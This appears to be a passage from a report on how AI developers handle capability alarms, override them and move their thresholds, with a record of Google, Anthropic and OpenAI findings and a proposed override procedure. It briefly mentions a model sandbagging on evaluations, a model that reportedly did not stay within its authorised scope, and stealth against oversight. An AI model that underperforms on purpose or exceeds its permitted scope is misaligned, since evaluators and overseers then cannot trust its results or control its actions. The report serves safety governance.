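Suppose the developer in the running example reviews three of its 12 indicators. The first tests whether a model can diagnose failed biology experiments. The second is an old set of single-step hacking challenges. Its false-alarm probability was 5 percent when the developer set the alarm level, but every recent model has set it off, and specialists have cleared all of those models. The third tests situational awareness.

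| Question | Biology troubleshooting | Old hacking challenges | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could cause an alarm? | Real skill, leaked answers or a lucky run | General coding skill, which all new models have | Real skill, or hints in the test files |
| What happens if nobody acts? | A novice might get expert help with a weapon | Probably nothing, since harder attacks still defeat the models | Little, unless the model can also evade oversight |
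| What is the action? | Restrict access and start a trial with human novices | None that specialists still consider useful | None by itself |
| Who owns it? | Head of biology testing | Head of cyber testing | Head of oversight testing |
| How much time is there? | Work on safeguards must start within four weeks | Unknown, because the test no longer measures progress | Depends on the stealth result |
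| Decision | Keep as a high-priority alarm | Replace with multi-stage attacks | Change to a notice |

The biology indicator passes the review, but its novice trial takes three of the four weeks available before work on safeguards must begin. That leaves the owner one week to recruit participants and start the trial. The developer should recruit participants before any alarm occurs, or start preparing the safeguards during the trial.

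The old hacking challenges set off a disproportionate number of the alarms, so the developer replaces them with simulated multi-stage attacks and sets the alert to fire when a model completes a certain share of the steps. A threshold requiring a complete attack might miss a model that could already do most of the work for a human attacker.

A high score for situational awareness matters mainly if the model is also good at stealth, so the notice goes to the owner of the stealth indicator, who needs it to judge how serious a stealth alarm would be. If the developer's framework required action on situational awareness alone, the team would have to amend the framework before making this change.

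Before the review, at least one indicator fired in every round, because the old hacking challenges always did. If the new hacking test has a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the developer now has 11 independent indicators at that rate, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 43 percent. Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the old challenges, since turning one healthy indicator into a notice reduced the chance only from 46 to 43 percent.

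The developer could replay last year's four rounds to check the new set, but seeing no false alarms would prove little. Even if the true chance of a false alarm were 43 percent a round, four independent rounds would have about a one in ten chance of showing none. The developer should therefore keep recording what each alarm led to and how long the owner took to respond. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate treats both very short and very long response times as warning signs. If a specialist clears a complex biology alarm in an afternoon, someone should check how they did it.

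The old hacking challenges can still be useful as a different kind of alarm. The Norwegian guideline suggests that a system could also warn operators when an expected alarm fails to occur. Every recent model solves these challenges, so a new model that fails them may be sandbagging, or the testing software may be broken. The developer should find out why the model failed before trusting its low scores on the other indicators.

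## Deciding whether an alarm may be overridden or its threshold moved

A developer that doubts an alarm can clear it by gathering evidence that the capability is absent, override it without settling whether the model has the capability, or move the alert threshold so that the same score won't set off an alarm next time. A careful developer may have good reasons for any of these, but a developer that simply wants to release its model will give similar reasons.

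### The record of alarms in 2025 and 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published at least 13 findings that a model had reached, might have reached or was near a capability threshold. The table leaves out routine cases, such as later OpenAI models that kept a High rating.

| Date | Model and domain | First finding | How the developer resolved it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Reached the alert threshold | Below the capability threshold | Early warning or poor proxy |
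| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, CBRN | Could not rule out the capability | Released with stronger safeguards | Cannot be settled |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High, as a precaution | Released with stronger safeguards | Cannot be settled |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, cyber | Reached the alert threshold | Below the capability threshold | Early warning or poor proxy |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN | Could not rule out the capability | Below the capability threshold | False, on Google's account |
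| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, cyber | Reached the alert threshold | Below the capability threshold | Early warning or poor proxy |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution | Released with stronger safeguards | Cannot be settled |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | Reached the alert threshold | Below the capability threshold | Early warning or poor proxy |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Could not rule out Critical | Named Critical in September | Confirmed by OpenAI |
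| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, cyber, CBRN and stealth (three findings) | Could not rule out that it was approaching each level | Added safeguards | Open |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, cyber | Rated Critical | Released to a few vetted customers | Confirmed by OpenAI |

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. According to Reuters, the concern was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The table excludes this case because that concern is about behaviour, not capability.

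Only the Deep Think finding on CBRN weapons can fairly be called a false alarm. Google reversed it after further analysis, but Google was also the company that had raised it.

The two Critical ratings have the strongest support. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla's classification is rare evidence from outside OpenAI. It doesn't confirm the rating by itself, because the Critical threshold also requires a model to exploit such flaws, or carry out whole attacks, without human help.

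The precautionary cases will probably never be settled. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) includes trials of whether the model could help people acquire bioweapons, virology tasks and red-teaming by experts. Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and called the step precautionary and provisional. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asks whether those tests supported the decision. Experience since the release can't settle this, because an absence of attacks could mean either that the model lacked the capability or that the safeguards worked. The decision may also have been right even if the model was harmless, since a rule-out test requires safeguards whenever the evidence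 is inconclusive.

OpenAI's High ratings have the same problem. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, which suggests that its February precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex was at worst a few months early. But the later assessment doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex itself could do.

Gemini 4 Argon makes it more likely that Google's earlier cyber alerts were early warnings. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber capability threshold, according to its safety report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved most of the single-step challenges but none of the multi-stage attacks. There would be less reason to expect this progression if the old challenges had nothing to do with real attacks. But an alert threshold already signals that a model may be approaching a capability threshold, so readers can't tell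 from Google's wording whether Argon was closer than its predecessors or Google had become more cautious. The concern at least did not extend to every area, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

Nobody can calculate a useful predictive value from this record. Of the 13 findings, Google concluded that five did not reach the capability threshold, OpenAI confirmed that two did, and six remain open. The share of true alarms could therefore be anywhere from 15 percent (2 of 13) to 62 percent (8 of 13). Several findings also concern closely related models, and developers may not publish every alarm.

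### Rules for changing a test after it fires

Under the response plan in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), described earlier, Anthropic could resume a paused training run without new safeguards only after clearing the model, writing new tests and amending the policy. The board had to approve the amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

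The order of these steps made the rule much stricter, because Anthropic couldn't restart training on a promise to write a better test later. The rule's main weakness was that Anthropic's own staff judged whether the test was too conservative, and a halted training run gave them a strong incentive to decide that it was.

Under the policy, if a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only if it consulted governments and explained the decision to the public as fully as possible.

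None of this applies to Anthropic's current policy, which relies on judgement instead of fixed tests, so a badly designed test can't force a pause. But the developer can then become more lenient without changing any written number, which leaves outsiders less to compare. Thezvi sees the same trend towards holistic assessment across the industry. He argues that it works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the three leading companies' decisions reasonable so far.

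Google still uses alert thresholds and can change them in either direction. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google may adjust them if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, which would normally mean lowering them. After an alarm, the response plan may also include updating the alert threshold, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold. This would normally mean raising an alert threshold that fires too early.

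In the earlier 20-challenge test, the alert threshold is 12 and a model at the capability threshold solves about 18. Suppose models gain up to four challenges between assessments. The developer could then justify raising the alert threshold to 14, because a model that scored 13 would reach at most 17 by the next assessment. It could not justify 15, because a model could score 14 without setting off the alarm and reach 18 before anyone tested it again. If models began to gain up to seven challenges between assessments, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 11. Random variation in scores would call for a wider margin in both cases.

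Google's two conditions don't require this calculation or any outside approval. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. A specialist who thinks a threshold change is premature also has no published route for stopping it.

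### Correction or normalisation of deviance

Moving a threshold can be a way to correct an inaccurate alarm, and in cybersecurity this will sometimes be necessary. The Frontier Model Forum points out that new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders patch old ones, so a skill that counts as advanced today may later become common. An alert threshold can therefore become wrong even if the test and the model stay the same. If the developer refuses to correct it, its own experts won't believe the alarm.

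The other way is as normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed no damage from hot gas, but engineers found some as early as 1981. They analysed each new case, judged the risk acceptable and treated the shuttle's safe return as support for that judgement. Over time, they began to expect the damage instead of treating it as a warning. In January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

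Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed the rules. Her account is relevant to threshold changes because a developer can also make those in full compliance with its framework. NASA had a formal alarm, a launch constraint it placed on the shuttle in 1985 because of the seals, but a manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the final launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

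A series of small threshold changes could have the same effect. If the developer with the 20-challenge test raises its alert threshold by two each time it clears a model, three revisions take it from 12 to 18 and eliminate the safety buffer, even though each change looks modest. To prevent this, the developer should always compare a proposed threshold with the capability threshold and the expected rate of progress, not with the previous alert threshold.

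The reason for a change is the most useful sign of whether it is justified. A justified correction rests on evidence about the test, such as leaked answers or a trial in which people with access to a high-scoring model still couldn't do the dangerous task. "The last three models were fine" is a much weaker reason, because safe outcomes below the capability threshold are little help in locating that threshold. A change is also more credible if the developer would have made it without an alarm.

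The direction of past changes also matters. If a developer's errors were equally likely to make a test too strict or too lenient, the chance that six corrections in a row would all loosen it would be 1 in 64. A run of loosening changes isn't proof of bad faith, because old tests tend to become too easy, but in that case the developer should also be introducing harder tests that can still trigger an alarm.

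The evidence is mixed on whether Google's change to its CBRN indicator was justified. Deep Think set off the old alert. In September 2025, Google published version 3 of its framework, with an assessment method that it describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new CBRN alert threshold, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA-cloning benchmark. It showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting benchmark. An outside observer could also see a more capable model pass under a revised standard if the change were a case of normalisation of deviance.

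Other facts suggest that this was a correction. Google revised its method for every domain at once, and the cyber alert kept firing. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro. It also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work and so provided evidence closer to the actual harm. In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CBRN threshold, which shows that the revised assessment can still raise an alarm. On balance, correction seems the better explanation. Google could make the case much stronger by publishing whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert.

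OpenAI faced a similar temptation in August 2026. It was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* while it decided whether Astra was Critical, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI could have avoided the rating by loosening the definition, but its announcement naming Astra on 1 September gave substantively the same definition of Critical as its 7 August announcement.

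### What a ban on overrides would cost

If overrides are so easily abused, a developer might consider forbidding them. Strom and colleagues tested something close to this in a hospital trial, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to usual practice or to an alert that was almost impossible to override. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding.

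The hard stop had a large effect, given how routinely doctors override ordinary drug alerts. Clinicians gave up on the order after 57 percent of hard-stop alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent of alerts in the control group (20 of 148). But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

The trial shows that banning overrides can cause harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. The researchers noticed the four delays because each involved an identifiable patient, whereas nobody can identify a patient who would have bled without the alert. Four delays in 194 alerts is also a small number for estimating a rate.

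A ban on overriding capability alarms would also harm people. GPT-6 Cyber's work on Firefox has already led to fixes, and CNA reports that OpenAI also disclosed 304 critical findings in Linux, with proposed patches. If a false alarm kept such a model from everyone, those flaws would stay open for longer. But a wrongly released model could do far more damage than a wrongly prescribed drug, and a developer can't always withdraw the model.

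The four patients needed exceptions for their own cases, which did not require letting all hospital staff dismiss the alert. A developer can make similarly narrow exceptions. For example, OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. An exception for vetted defenders prevents much of the harm from delay while the alarm remains in force for general release.

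### Whether fatigue is the right diagnosis

Google's eight findings in the table cover five models over roughly a year and a half, far too few findings to desensitise anyone. The published responses don't suggest fatigue either. Google kept its cyber safeguards after each alert and added new ones for Argon, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra after its first inconclusive finding. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to publish and would be especially unlikely to announce that they had ignored an alarm.

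Lost credibility is a more plausible danger. If developers report that they "cannot rule out" a capability in every new model and then release each one, readers can no longer use the phrase to tell which models deserve more concern. A developer can reduce this problem by reporting how its estimate has changed since the last model. Gupta (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also stresses the difference between a preliminary screening signal and a confirmed finding of risk. Readers who know that an announcement was only a screening result have less reason to feel misled when the developer later clears the model.

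Commercial pressure could weaken the response to an alarm even when everyone believes it, because responding is expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power its work requires. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, while its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

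Some frameworks explicitly allow a weaker response when competitors have released similar models. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Under its own framework, Google considers other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. It reasons that its release adds little risk if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

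The argument is sound for a single release, because withholding a tool protects few people if attackers already have an equivalent one. But every developer can use the same argument, so the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' models from its baseline to avoid this "race to the bottom". A developer that counts rivals' models should at least record the decision as an override, because the alarm was true and the developer chose a weaker response for reasons unrelated to the test.

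The kind of alarm fatigue seen in hospitals is more likely among people who review the logs of AI agents. Monitors check so many harmless actions that even a low error rate can produce a steady stream of false alarms. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Staff who handle both these monitors' alarms and capability alarms could carry habits from one to the other, so a developer should give the two jobs to different people where it can.

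### An override procedure

A workable procedure first limits what anyone may override. Nobody should override the easily reversed precautions that start at the first alarm, or publish a model's weights before the developer has cleared the alarm. Overrides are for decisions between these extremes, such as continuing a training run or giving a limited group access.

Anyone requesting an override should give written reasons before the work continues. They should state the score, the action the developer won't take, the estimated chance that the capability is present, and the result that would prove the decision wrong. They must also state whether noise or a poor proxy caused the alarm, and include the test results that support this. Neither explanation applies if the alarm was a correct early warning. Costs and competitors' releases should go under a separate heading, so that readers can see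 whether the evidence alone would have justified the decision.

Someone independent then has to agree. In the running example, 18 of every 67 alarms are true. A reviewer who judges nine in ten alarms correctly, whether true or false, would override 44 of the 49 false alarms but also about two of the true ones, which is one wrongful override for every 37 alarms. If a second, equally accurate reviewer must agree and the two err independently, they wrongly override only one alarm in 370. They still override 40 of the 49 false alarms, only four fewer than one reviewer would.

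The benefit of a second review disappears if the second reviewer simply trusts the first. The second reviewer should form a view from the raw results before reading the request, and should not report to anyone responsible for the release. A stricter design at OpenAI would require the board committee's consent whenever leadership wants weaker safeguards than the Safety Advisory Group advised. Staff also need a way to report an improper override. Anthropic's 2023 policy planned a channel for non-compliance reports, which could be anonymous.

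Every override needs an expiry date, after which the required action starts unless the reviewers approve a new request. The safety buffer limits how long an override can reasonably last. In the earlier example with a 12-week buffer, an override that stops work on the safeguards can last no more than four weeks, including renewals. An override should also end early if a new checkpoint is materially more capable, because the reasons for the override applied to the old one.

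Before the expiry date, the developer retests the model with fresh tasks. It has to choose the test in advance. Suppose it instead tries five replacement tests on a dangerous model, each with a sensitivity of 90 percent, and keeps one that raises no alarm. If the tests err independently, it has a 41 percent chance of finding such a test (1 − 0.9^5).

A permanent threshold change is effectively an override with no end date, so the developer should require more evidence for it than for a temporary override. It shouldn't validate the new threshold only on the model that set off the alarm, because it can always pick a threshold just above that model's score. Planted cases, like those suggested earlier for checking quieter settings, can show whether the revised test still detects anything. The developer can also report results under both thresholds for the next two models.

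The last part is a public log with the date, domain, type of alarm, action not taken, approvers, expiry date and outcome. Dangerous technical details can go into a confidential version for auditors. The log should also report periods without any overrides, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were none or they weren't published. If NASA's six waivers had been in a log that every launch official had to read, they would at least have known there was a constraint to discuss.

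### What an outside assessor can check

An assessor with access to test records can look for evidence that the procedure works in practice.

| Question | Evidence to request | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Did every alarm enter the log? | Raw scores for all checkpoints, with dates | Scores above the alert threshold with no entry |
| Did the rules change during a decision? | Dated versions of the framework and scoring software | A looser rule that appeared after the score |
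| Would the old threshold have fired? | New models scored under both thresholds | Alarms that ended only because of the revision |
| Can the revised test still fire? | Results from planted cases | No case that sets it off |
| Did the second reviewer work independently? | Both reviewers' notes, with times and reporting lines | Approval within minutes, or copied reasons |
| Did overrides expire? | Records of what happened on each expiry date | Repeated renewals, or no action |
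| Did the safeguards arrive in time? | The date of the alarm and the date each safeguard became active | Preparation that took longer than the buffer |

The number of overrides that reviewers refuse is also informative. If 27 percent of alarms are true, as in the running example, and reviewers override ten in a row, the chance that all ten were false is only about 4 percent (0.73^10). A developer with three alarms a year would need more than three years to reach ten. An assessor can get an answer sooner by slipping invented cases into the review, some with strong evidence of danger, and counting how many the reviewers override.

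Assessors without access can do much less. They can compare the wording of thresholds across announcements, as with Astra, and note when a stronger model passes a test that a weaker one failed, but they can't rescore a model against a threshold the developer keeps secret. Anthropic has committed to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, according to the GovAI post, while Google's framework provides for outside involvement only "as needed". An assessor negotiating access should ask first for the raw scores and the dated thresholds, because most of the other checks depend on them.
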